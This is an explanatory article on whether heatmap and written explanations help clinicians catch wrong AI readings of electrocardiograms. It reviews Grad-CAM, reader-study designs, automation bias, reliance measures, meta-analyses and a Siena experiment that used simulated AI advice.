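# Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong AI readings of electrocardiograms?

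## How AI reads an ECG and what a reader study measures

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is among the cheapest and most common tests in medicine. Engineers began trying to automate its interpretation in the early 1960s, and nearly every modern machine provides a suggested diagnosis with the trace. According to Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* (2021), neural networks now interpret ECGs better than the older programs and also draw conclusions from the trace that no cardiologist would attempt.

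A neural network's predictions come without reasons, so its developers often add an explanation. This can be anything shown with a prediction to justify it, such as a heatmap (colouring over the trace that marks the parts with most influence on the prediction), a marked segment or a written reason. Hicks and colleagues argue that a doctor who can see how an algorithm reached its decision can prevent "rare but potentially fatal mistakes". But a convincing explanation could also persuade the doctor to accept a wrong reading. Finding out which happens takes experiments in which clinicians are shown wrong readings, and there are few of these for ECGs.

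### The trace

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes on the chest and limbs to produce twelve leads. Each lead is a graph of voltage against time, recorded from a different angle on the heart. Every normal heartbeat produces the same sequence on the graph. The P wave, a small bump, marks the activation of the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The QRS complex, a tall narrow spike, marks the activation of the ventricles, which do most of the pumping. The ST segment, normally almost flat, and the T wave follow as the ventricles recover electrically. Clinicians look at the shape, height and spacing of these features. In atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, the organised P wave disappears.

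The ST segment is especially important because it can show a heart attack. When a clot blocks a coronary artery, the muscle downstream starts to die, and the injured muscle shifts the ST segment, usually upward in the leads nearest the damage. Enough elevation in the relevant leads meets the criteria for ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), and the patient goes straight to the catheterisation laboratory, where a cardiologist reopens the artery.

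The STEMI criteria are crude. Powerful Medical's *Detect STEMI and OMI with Queen of Hearts™ AI ECG* reports that half of occlusion myocardial infarctions (OMI, heart attacks from a blocked coronary artery, which may show only subtly on the ECG) don't meet them. It also reports that 25 to 40% of catheterization laboratory activations for suspected STEMI are false alarms. The company sells an AI alternative, which gives it a reason to report high error rates, but errors clearly occur in both directions. A clinician who accepts a wrong AI reading may miss a blocked artery or send a patient for an unnecessary invasive procedure.

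### What the model puts out

An AI-ECG model is a neural network that takes an ECG recording and outputs a diagnosis, a probability or a measurement. The input is usually a grid of numbers, with one column per lead and one row per instant. The network in *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues, 2025) takes simulated ECGs of 200 time steps by 12 leads and outputs 24 probabilities, one for each region of the heart where an abnormal conduction pathway might lie. The network of Hicks and colleagues estimates the QT interval, from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, with an average error of about 3 milliseconds. Tempus ECG-PH, which US regulators cleared in August 2026 to detect signs of pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs), returns only a yes or a no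 (Hodson, *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*, 2026).

A clinician can check only some of these outputs against the trace. If a model reports an infarction or atrial fibrillation, the clinician can inspect the ST segments or look for P waves, and disagree. But telling a patient's sex from the ECG is "nearly impossible" for a cardiologist, while the network of Hicks and colleagues gets it right 89% of the time. The model in *A New Biomarker of Aging Derived From Electrocardiograms Improves Risk Prediction* is off by about seven years on average when it estimates a person's age, and no human reader could identify the traces on which it is off by twenty. The review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* lists several medical targets that doctors have not traditionally diagnosed from the trace, including weak pumping function, pulmonary hypertension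 and risk of death. *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*, a review of evidence up to May 2026, includes the field's shift from describing waveforms to detecting hidden disease among its most notable findings.

The results for the sex model partly show whether an explanation can help a doctor check a prediction that they couldn't otherwise check. The model's heatmaps pointed to the QRS complex, especially the downslope of the R wave, the upward spike in that complex. Hicks and colleagues then built a simple formula from the duration of the QRS complex and the height and timing of its waves. It reached 73% accuracy, against 69% for QRS duration alone and 89% for the network. Even researchers who used the heatmap to look in the right place and measured by computer recovered only a small part of what the network had found.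 A doctor glancing at the same heatmap can judge little more than whether the highlighted area seems sensible.

Whether a reader can check the model's answer also depends on their expertise. An expert may see faint signs of an OMI in a trace that looks normal to a junior doctor. For the junior doctor, the model's answer is then as hard to check as a guess about the patient's age.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

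A common way to compute a heatmap is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced for photographs in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters along the input. Each filter produces a feature map, a row of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to fairly complex patterns while their maps still preserve position.

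1. Pick a diagnosis and take the network's raw score for it, before the network converts scores to probabilities. For each position in each feature map, compute the gradient: how much the score would rise if the response there were slightly stronger.
2. Average the gradients within each feature map. This gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the maps together, position by position.
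4. Keep the positive part and set everything negative to zero.
5. Stretch the result to the length of the trace and colour it in.

For an ECG with feature maps that run along time, steps 2 to 4 are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_t^k}, \qquad L_t^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_t^k\right)$$

where $y^c$ is the score for diagnosis $c$, $A_t^k$ is the response of feature map $k$ at position $t$, $T$ is the number of positions, $\alpha_k^c$ is the weight of map $k$, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. (For photographs the average runs over height and width instead.)

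A toy network might have two feature maps of four positions each. Map 1 is (0, 2, 4, 0), with an average gradient of 0.5. Map 2 is (3, 1, 0, 0), with an average gradient of −0.5. Weighting each map by its average gradient and adding the results gives (−1.5, 0.5, 2, 0). Step 4 replaces the negative value with zero, so the heatmap is (0, 0.5, 2, 0). The third position is bright, the second is faint, and the first is as blank as the fourth.

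Yet the first position held evidence against the diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because in a photograph they probably belong to another object, and keeping them made the maps worse at locating the right one. On an ECG, a doctor who wonders whether the model is wrong therefore sees only the evidence for its answer.

Stretching the map also makes it less precise. *Robust and Generalizable Atrial Fibrillation Detection from ECG Using Time-Frequency Fusion* (2026) fills in the gaps by linear interpolation and notes that this may smooth the map or shift it slightly. The paper describes the regional pattern as robust, but an ST segment lasts only about a tenth of a second, so a small shift could move the colour onto a neighbouring wave.

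Some explanations also do not show which lead mattered. If a network's filters combine the twelve leads from the start, Grad-CAM yields only one value per instant. Ragonesi and colleagues tried three network designs and used the one with two-dimensional filters for their explanations because it allowed a separate result for each lead. Hicks and colleagues compute importance per lead and then average over the leads. An averaged map can show that the ST segment mattered, but a cardiologist also wants to know in which leads, because that indicates which part of the heart is affected.

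What the finished maps look like depends on the diagnosis. In *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Electrocardiogram Classification* (2026) the colour on a normal beat sits around the QRS complex, and on an abnormal one it spreads to the ST segment and T wave. The atrial fibrillation model highlights the place where the P wave ought to be. Its developers take this as a sign that the network has learned to detect the missing wave, which is plausible, but the colour marks a location and leaves the reader to work out what is wrong there. (Whether the colours reflect what the network really used is a separate question.)

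Written explanations can fill that gap, or appear to. The system in *Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs* (2026) draws the twelve leads as a single picture and computes Grad-CAM maps for the three most likely diagnoses. A language model that can take images then writes a report from this evidence and a condensed guide to ECG interpretation.

### One commercial display

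PMcardio, an app from Powerful Medical, reads a 12-lead ECG from a photograph or a digital file. Its heart attack model is called Queen of Hearts, and Powerful Medical (2026) announced in September that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised it. The app gives a probability for each category. An example on the product page shows 88% for "STEMI equivalent", 5% for a high-risk infarction without ST elevation and 1% for a milder form of oxygen shortage.

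Powerful Medical's *ECGxplain™* (2025) describes an explanation with two parts. The software scores each lead's influence by removing that lead and measuring how the prediction changes. A lead with no score had little or no effect. Blue shading behind the trace marks the important segments, and darker shading means a segment matters more. The company says that the model takes into account segments of 2.5 seconds, but it doesn't explain how the shading is calculated. According to one caption, the software provides a heatmap "for every positive case"; according to another, it provides one for every case. If it does so only for positive cases, clinicians would get no explanation when the model misses a heart attack.

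Powerful Medical says the display is meant to help clinicians understand why the model flagged a case and to build trust and confidence. The company does not offer evidence that the display helps anyone spot a false alarm.

### Designs and measures

Testing whether explanations help requires a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians interpret the same set of cases under different conditions and researchers score their readings against a reference diagnosis. The reference can come from a panel of cardiologists or from a later test such as coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. The later test is safer for infarctions that experts can miss on the trace.

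In a within-reader design, every clinician works under every condition and so acts as their own control. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation of the 12-lead Electrocardiogram*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues had each of 30 junior doctors read the same 100 ECGs three times: unaided, with one computer diagnosis, and with four to choose from. Clinicians in such a design can remember cases or improve with practice. Novotny and colleagues left four weeks between rounds, and half the doctors did the single-diagnosis round before the unaided one. In a between-reader design, each clinician works under only one condition. This avoids the memory problem, but doctors differ a lot in skill, and it takes many of them to average that out.

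Studies also differ in when readers see the AI's advice. In a human-first study, the reader commits to a diagnosis, then sees the AI's answer and may revise, so researchers can observe any change directly. In an AI-first study, the reader sees the advice from the start, as on an ECG machine's printout. This is closer to much of clinical practice, but researchers must infer the advice's influence by comparing groups or rounds.

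The AI in a reader study may be real or simulated. A real model makes natural errors, but a good one makes few, so a small study may have hardly any to analyse. Simulated advice lets the researchers choose which cases get wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues did this with mammograms, in a study that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They told 27 radiologists that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. The study measured how people respond to what they believe is AI, at an error rate the researchers chose, so the figures may not carry over to a deployed tool.

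Accuracy is the share of cases in which the reader's final answer matches the reference. The agreement rate is the share in which it matches the AI's answer, right or wrong. Over-reliance, often called automation bias, is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 ECGs. A reader who accepts every answer has 80% accuracy and 100% agreement, and over-relies in all 20 cases where the model is wrong. Another reader accepts 70 of the right answers, wrongly rejects the other ten, and replaces all 20 wrong answers with the correct diagnosis, which gives 90% accuracy and 70% agreement. A rise in agreement can therefore be good or bad, depending on how accuracy changes when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

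Clinicians report their trust in the system by rating it on a questionnaire. The rating measures an attitude, which may not match behavior, since a clinician can report trusting the system and still overrule it, or report distrusting it and still follow it. Confidence is a separate measure of how certain clinicians are about their own diagnosis.

### Wrong computer diagnoses without explanations

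Researchers tested how wrong computer diagnoses affect doctors long before heatmap explanations. In *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) gave 30 residents 23 ECGs to read with or without the computer's diagnosis. Novotny and colleagues report that the incorrect diagnoses significantly influenced the residents.

*The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (Southern and Arnsten, 2009) used a between-reader design in which some residents saw an ECG with a wrong computer reading and others saw the same ECG without it. The wrong reading had no detectable effect on how residents interpreted the trace, but it made them more likely to recommend revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow (30% with the wrong reading against 10% without). One ECG is limited evidence, but a study that scores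 only the diagnosis could miss this kind of harm.

The largest of these experiments had 30 junior doctors, half of them training in cardiology and half in other specialties. Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, analysed 9,000 readings that almost certainly come from this experiment, since the number and conditions match. In the round with one diagnosis, half of the diagnoses were deliberately wrong, and the doctors had to confirm each or write their own. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell by 43.20% among the cardiology trainees and by 58.95% among the others. Bond and colleagues do not name the baseline in their abstract, so it is unclear whether the comparison is with unaided reading or with correct advice.

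The agreement rates that Novotny and colleagues report are easier to interpret. Cardiology trainees agreed with 89.6% of the computer's correct diagnoses and 30.7% of its wrong ones, while the other trainees agreed with 87.5% and 42.3%. The difference between the groups on wrong diagnoses could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Some of those who agreed with a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake unaided, so the percentages somewhat overstate the computer's influence. They could also understate its influence in practice, because doctors may well be less guarded with a computer that seldom fails than with one that is wrong half the time.

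Both groups did better when shown four possible diagnoses than when shown a single diagnosis that was sometimes wrong. However, the four-diagnosis round always came last, and its list always included the right answer, which is not guaranteed with a real system.

The doctors also rated their confidence from 1 to 10, but confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. Among cardiology trainees, the correlation between confidence and the score for the reading was 0.21 without a computer diagnosis and 0.12 when the computer diagnosis was wrong.

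## How an explanation could expose a wrong prediction

Suppose an AI-ECG model reports atrial fibrillation, and the heatmap is brightest over a burst of muscle noise between two beats. A clinician who sees this can guess that the noise hid the P waves and the model treated their absence as a sign of the arrhythmia. The clinician turns to a cleaner lead, finds the P waves and rejects the diagnosis. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe the same hope for AI advice in general, that an explanation should help people know when to be sceptical, for instance when it doesn't "make sense".

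Four things have to be true for this to work:

1. The heatmap is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model actually used.
2. The heatmap looks different when the model is wrong.
3. The reader knows what the heatmap should look like.
4. The reader acts on the mismatch and overrules the model.

The heatmap leads readers to reject a wrong prediction only if all four conditions hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. If each condition held for 80% of the model's errors, independently of the others, the heatmap would lead readers to reject only about 41% of those errors.

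### Is the heatmap faithful?

Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, tested 12 ways of computing heatmaps, including Grad-CAM, on networks that read median beats. A median beat is one representative heartbeat that software builds from a ten-second recording. The researchers used nearly all of their 873,710 ECGs from a hospital in Utrecht for training, and the test set had only 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients. For each of nine diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks performed well, with an average AUROC above 0.95 for every diagnosis. AUROC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random ECG with the diagnosis than to a random ECG without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

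The most direct test was to damage the parts of the beat that a heatmap marked as important. If the network used them, its predictions should get much worse. Arends and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked points with values interpolated from their neighbours plus a little noise, 1% of the data at a time up to 30%. With SmoothGrad, a method that averages the network's sensitivity over many slightly noisy copies of the ECG, AUROC fell to about 0.50. With Grad-CAM, it fell only to 0.92. A doctor who inspected the region that Grad-CAM coloured would therefore have been looking at a part of the beat that the network largely did not need.

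SmoothGrad had a different problem, which appeared when the researchers replaced one atrial fibrillation network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a faithful heatmap should lose all resemblance to the original. Most methods passed this test, but SmoothGrad and two others still produced maps that partly resembled the originals after every layer was random. Part of what these maps show probably comes from the shape of the ECG itself.

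For each diagnosis, Arends and colleagues also compared the ten networks' heatmaps of the same ECGs. For most methods, the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65. A company could therefore retrain its model, keep the same accuracy and end up with heatmaps that look different. These differences don't prove that the maps are unfaithful, because the ten networks could reach the same answer from different features.

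Grad-CAM has done much better in other ECG tests. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) compared eleven methods and ranked Grad-CAM first by a large margin. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* (2026) used Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Removing the highest-ranked 20% of features cut the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for random features.

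Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. One measure in the 2022 comparison was a localisation score, which is higher when a heatmap highlights the abnormal part of the trace, whether or not the network used that part. The tasks may matter too. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, so they may be good enough to find one abnormal beat in a long recording but too blurry to pick out a feature within a single beat. A good result for Grad-CAM on one network is weak evidence that it will work on another, so developers need to test the heatmap on the model they are going to ship.

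### Do errors show up in the heatmap?

A perfectly faithful heatmap could still look normal when the model is wrong. The error in the opening example is easy to spot because the model relied on muscle noise, which no cardiologist would use. But many errors probably come from misreading the right part of the trace. For example, healthy young people often have slightly raised ST segments. If a model mistook these for a sign of a heart attack, its heatmap would be bright over the ST segment, just as it would be if the model had correctly detected a heart attack, so a cardiologist who checked it would find nothing odd.

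Missed diagnoses are even harder to expose. If the model classifies an infarction as normal, a Grad-CAM heatmap shows only the parts of the trace that supported that classification.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate an AI's systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which don't. If all the errors are random, judging case by case is pointless, and the best policy is to follow the AI every time if it is more accurate than the person on average and ignore it every time if less accurate. The case for heatmaps therefore depends on a good share of a model's errors being systematic and on the pattern being visible in the colours.

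Developers could check whether an explanation exposes wrong predictions by comparing the heatmaps of right and wrong predictions, but they often look only at the right ones. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques* reports that, averaged over correctly classified samples, the QRS complex received 61.4% of the importance, the P wave 19.7% and the T wave 14.2%. These figures fit clinical expectations, but they don't show whether misclassified samples have a different profile. If the profile is the same, the heatmap would be useless for catching errors.

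### Does the reader know what to expect?

Hicks and colleagues concluded from their heatmaps that their network analyses ECGs much as trained cardiologists do. This comparison requires knowing how cardiologists read the feature in question. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* describes interpretability as particularly important for conditions that doctors don't traditionally diagnose from the trace. A physician may hesitate to act on such a prediction without knowing whether it rests on physiology or on an artefact. But most physicians have the least idea of what a correct heatmap would look like for these conditions, so they are least able to use the explanation to check the prediction.

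Sometimes the expected pattern is too common to expose a wrong prediction. The same review reports that heatmaps for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle, were brightest over the ST segment and T wave, which the disease often distorts. Many other conditions distort them too, so a false alarm might well produce the same heatmap.

A reader with the wrong expectation can also reject a correct prediction. Atrial fibrillation removes the P waves and makes the spacing between QRS complexes irregular. A doctor who expects colour only where the P wave should be might see bright QRS complexes and wrongly conclude that the model has made a mistake.

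Clinicians could learn what to expect from heatmaps by seeing many of them and then finding out which predictions were right. They might have to relearn this each time the model is updated, because heatmaps in the Utrecht study varied a lot between networks trained on the same data.

### The white-box paradox

Even a reader who could spot the mismatch may not look for it. Federico Cabitza, a computer scientist at the University of Milano-Bicocca, and his colleagues argue that an explanation can make errors more likely, an effect they call the white-box paradox. A system that explains itself seems transparent (a white box rather than a black one), and users accept its mistakes because they feel they have seen how it works. Fregosi (2025), in *How to Explain in XAI?*, describes this as overtrust caused by the system's logic appearing intelligible or well justified, whether or not the advice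 is correct.

One reason to expect this is that people may read an explanation as a general sign of competence, as Schemmer and colleagues note. A heatmap that colours the ST segment gives the impression that the model examined the segment properly, but it shows only that the segment affected the answer. Bansal and colleagues also point to older psychology research in which people tended to agree with a claim once someone had explained it to them, even if the explanation was wrong.

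In *Painting the black box white* (2022), Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues stress that an explanation is another output of the system and can be wrong like any other. They gave ECG readers written explanations and found that those who rated the explanations highly also tended to trust AI more at the end of the study. Fregosi reports that misleading explanations made people's decisions worse even when the AI's recommendation was accurate, and calls this the XAI (explainable AI) halo effect.

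The hopeful argument can hold for some readers and the white-box paradox for others, or each can hold for the same reader on different days. They lead to opposite predictions only about how often readers get the diagnosis right when the AI is wrong. When the AI is right, explanations could improve accuracy under either argument, because a convincing reason for a correct answer helps whether or not the reader has checked it.

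### Splitting accuracy

A study that reports only average accuracy hides this quantity. If the AI is right on a fraction $p$ of cases, the reader's accuracy is

$$A = p \, a_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\, a_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ is the reader's accuracy on the cases where the AI is right and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ is their accuracy on the cases where it is wrong.

In an invented example, readers given unexplained advice reach the correct diagnosis in 90% of the cases where the AI is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. With explanations, these rates become 95% and 30%. If the AI is right 70% of the time, average accuracy is 75.0% without explanations (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40%) and 75.5% with them (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 30%). On average, the explanations seem to help slightly or do nothing, yet readers catch a quarter fewer of the AI's errors. In 1,000 ECGs, the explanations would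 produce 35 extra correct diagnoses where the AI is right and 30 extra mistakes where it is wrong.

Which condition looks better depends on how often the AI is right:

| AI's accuracy | Readers with unexplained advice | Readers with explained advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| 66.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 70% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 91.8% |

The two conditions have equal average accuracy at $p = 2/3$, where the gain of 5 points on the fraction $p$ of cases with right advice equals the loss of 10 points on the fraction $1-p$ with wrong advice. Explanations lower average accuracy below that value and raise it above, even though the readers behave the same way. Researchers who choose the AI's error rate can therefore unintentionally determine whether explanations appear to help or harm. Novotny and colleagues designed half of their single diagnoses to be wrong, so an explanation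 like the one in this example would look harmful in their study. The same explanation would look helpful with a model that is right 95% of the time.

The calculation unrealistically assumes that readers would behave the same way as the AI improved. It also counts every mistake equally. If a mistake made after wrong advice did twice as much harm as a failure to benefit from right advice (say, because the AI had missed a blocked artery), the break-even point would rise from 67% to 80%.

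### Two reliance ratios

The split still doesn't show how many readers the AI misled, because some of them would have been wrong anyway. Schemmer and colleagues get around this by recording the reader's answer before the advice as well as after it. They define two ratios:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the reader starts right, gets wrong advice and stays right}}{\text{cases where the reader starts right and gets wrong advice}}$$

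$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the reader starts wrong, gets right advice and ends right}}{\text{cases where the reader starts wrong and gets right advice}}$$

Low relative self-reliance is a sign of over-reliance, and low relative AI reliance is a sign of under-reliance.

Suppose 100 doctors read an ECG, the AI gives them all the same wrong diagnosis, and 40 end up with the right one. Suppose also that nobody who starts wrong ends up right. If 80 doctors were right before the advice, relative self-reliance is 40 out of 80, or 50%. If only 50 were right, it is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Final accuracy is 40% in both cases, but the AI misled 40 doctors in the first and 10 in the second.

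The ratios require a human-first design, since an AI-first reader never gives an unaided answer. They also leave out cases where the reader and the AI agree from the start. Neither ratio therefore counts a doctor who makes the same mistake as the model, notices an odd heatmap and then finds the correct diagnosis, even though the heatmap helped expose a wrong prediction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists other schemes that do count such a case, one as appropriate reliance and another as beneficial under-reliance. According to the review, there is still little research on whether these measures are valid across fields.

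Schemmer and colleagues used their ratios in an online experiment in which 199 crowd workers judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice. The AI was right on half of the reviews. One group saw only the AI's answer, and the other also saw the words that influenced it highlighted in colour, much like a heatmap. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with the highlighting and 29.6% without it (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 69.5% with the highlighting and 71.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54).

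Schemmer and colleagues take this to mean that the highlighting reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow the AI more often. But the test statistic implies a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the data are compatible with a fall of around ten points in self-reliance. The highlighting changed how people used the advice, but their ratings of trust in the AI were almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7.

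### What researchers learned from other tasks

Bansal and colleagues examined the studies from before 2020 that seemed to show that explanations help. In every one, the AI alone was more accurate than people, with or without its help. In one study on fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%. When the AI is so much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their accuracy, even an explanation that persuades them without informing them.

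Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, for example, the AI was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. Some workers saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Each condition had about 100 people.

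People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89% on the beer reviews, better than either people or the AI alone. People who also saw highlights for the AI's answer scored 88%. Explanations gave no significant gain on the other two tasks either. As in the invented example, explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, with little net change. This over-reliance was clearest for the beer reviews and the logic questions.

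This influential result has limits. The AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 beer reviews and seven of the 20 logic questions, so the estimates of how often people caught its errors rest on very few items. The comparison group also saw the AI's confidence, which is a useful warning sign, so explanations might have shown a larger benefit over the AI's answer alone. The participants were laypeople doing tasks that need no special training.

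Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for the AI's second choice. In a pilot study this seemed to reduce over-reliance, perhaps because it made people consider the alternative. In the main experiment, people who always saw evidence for both answers were about as accurate overall as people who saw an explanation for the AI's first choice alone. A third group saw evidence for both only when the AI's confidence was low. They agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. An ECG display could similarly add a second heatmap for the next most likely diagnosis, which would also restore some of the contrary evidence that Grad-CAM removes.

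Later experiments mostly had similar results. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples made participants better at taking good advice (relative AI reliance) than explanations that marked important features did. They also made participants worse at resisting bad advice (relative self-reliance) than no explanation did, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%.

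Written explanations from language models have had similar effects. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that they increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and sometimes more, with no meaningful gain in accuracy. People also took longer to decide, which would matter in an emergency department. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reported that written explanations raised the share of correct responses to AI advice by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that may well be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

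There is at least one result in the other direction. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* describes an online experiment in which 126 participants classified images. Explanations shown with confidence scores made people better at resisting wrong advice but worse at accepting right advice. This trade-off might also be a good one where the AI's errors are especially dangerous. None of these experiments found that explanations clearly improved both ratios at once, as would happen if they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

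### Pooled analyses

A meta-analysis combines many experiments, so it can detect effects that a single small study would miss. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites one that found no significant difference in people's performance between AI advice with and without explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, possibly the same one, that found much the same result.

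*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest analysis here, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within a group; 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either figure.

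This null result is weaker evidence than it seems, both that explanations don't help and that they do no harm. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and the two groups differed in many other ways. Their analysis also pooled overall measures of performance, such as accuracy. If explanations helped people when the advice was right and hurt them when it was wrong, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the two effects could cancel out.

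The newest analysis suggests that results with explanations differ depending on whether people learn the correct answer after each case. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants received this feedback. In a version dated August 2026, they report that explanations without feedback were associated with worse performance than the better of the human and the AI alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

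This fits the idea that people need to learn what an explanation looks like when the AI is wrong. But only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues told participants the correct answer after every review, and explanations still encouraged them to accept the AI's errors. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback.

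If feedback does matter, it should help ECG readers with some errors more than others. A doctor who sends a patient to the catheterisation laboratory learns within hours whether an artery was blocked, but a doctor who accepts a false "normal" and sends the patient home may never find out. Readers therefore get the fewest chances to learn from false "normal" readings, which are also the errors that heatmaps are worst at exposing.

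It is also unclear how far this applies to doctors. Some of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled used doctors, and others used crowd workers or students. The type of participant made no significant difference to the results, but another finding suggests that skill matters. Combining people and AI produced gains when the people were better than the AI alone (g = 0.46) and losses when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

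Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for different tasks. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. On this view, a cardiologist checking for a visible infarction is like the bird classifiers, while a junior doctor with a subtle OMI is more like the people judging hotel reviews.

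## An ECG experiment with written explanations, some of them wrong

Most participants in the online experiments had no training in the task. Federico Cabitza's group ran a comparable experiment at the University Hospital of Siena, in Italy, where 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 ECGs with advice from a simulated AI. The advice included a written reason each time and was wrong on six of the ECGs.

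The group published the results in two papers in 2023. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues) covers accuracy and reliance, alongside a similar experiment on knee MRI. In the title, rams are AI systems that give their advice first, and hounds are those that give it after the reader's own diagnosis. The journal version of *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza and colleagues) covers trust and the readers' opinions of the explanations.

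### How the experiment worked

The readers were 25 residents, whom the researchers call novices, and 19 specialists, whom they call experts. A cardiologist picked the ECGs from ECG Wave-Maven, an online repository with reference diagnoses. Five were simple, nine were of medium difficulty and six were difficult. The readers worked through them in a web questionnaire.

The researchers simulated the AI by setting its advice for each ECG in advance. They made the advice right on 14 of the 20 ECGs (70%) because similar readers in an earlier study had scored slightly lower. The same cardiologist wrote the explanations, but the researchers told the readers that the system had generated them. Eight of the 20 explanations were wrong or not fully relevant to the case, four for ECGs of medium difficulty and four for difficult ones.

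Every reader's first five ECGs came with a correct diagnosis and explanation, so that an early mistake wouldn't put anyone off the system. Of the other 15 ECGs, nine (60%) came with a correct diagnosis and eight with a faulty explanation.

The researchers randomly assigned 21 readers to a human-first arm and 23 to an AI-first arm, with equivalent expertise in each.

### One case in each arm

On one of the ECGs, the simulated AI's diagnosis was atrial fibrillation. A reader in the human-first arm saw the trace with a brief description of the case and typed a diagnosis. The questionnaire then showed the AI's diagnosis, and the reader could keep or revise the first answer. After that, the questionnaire showed the explanation, "absence of P waves and irregularities in the frequency of the QRS complexes", and the reader could confirm the previous diagnosis, switch to the AI's or enter a different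 one. Each reader therefore gave three diagnoses for each ECG, one unaided, one after seeing the AI's diagnosis and one after seeing the explanation.

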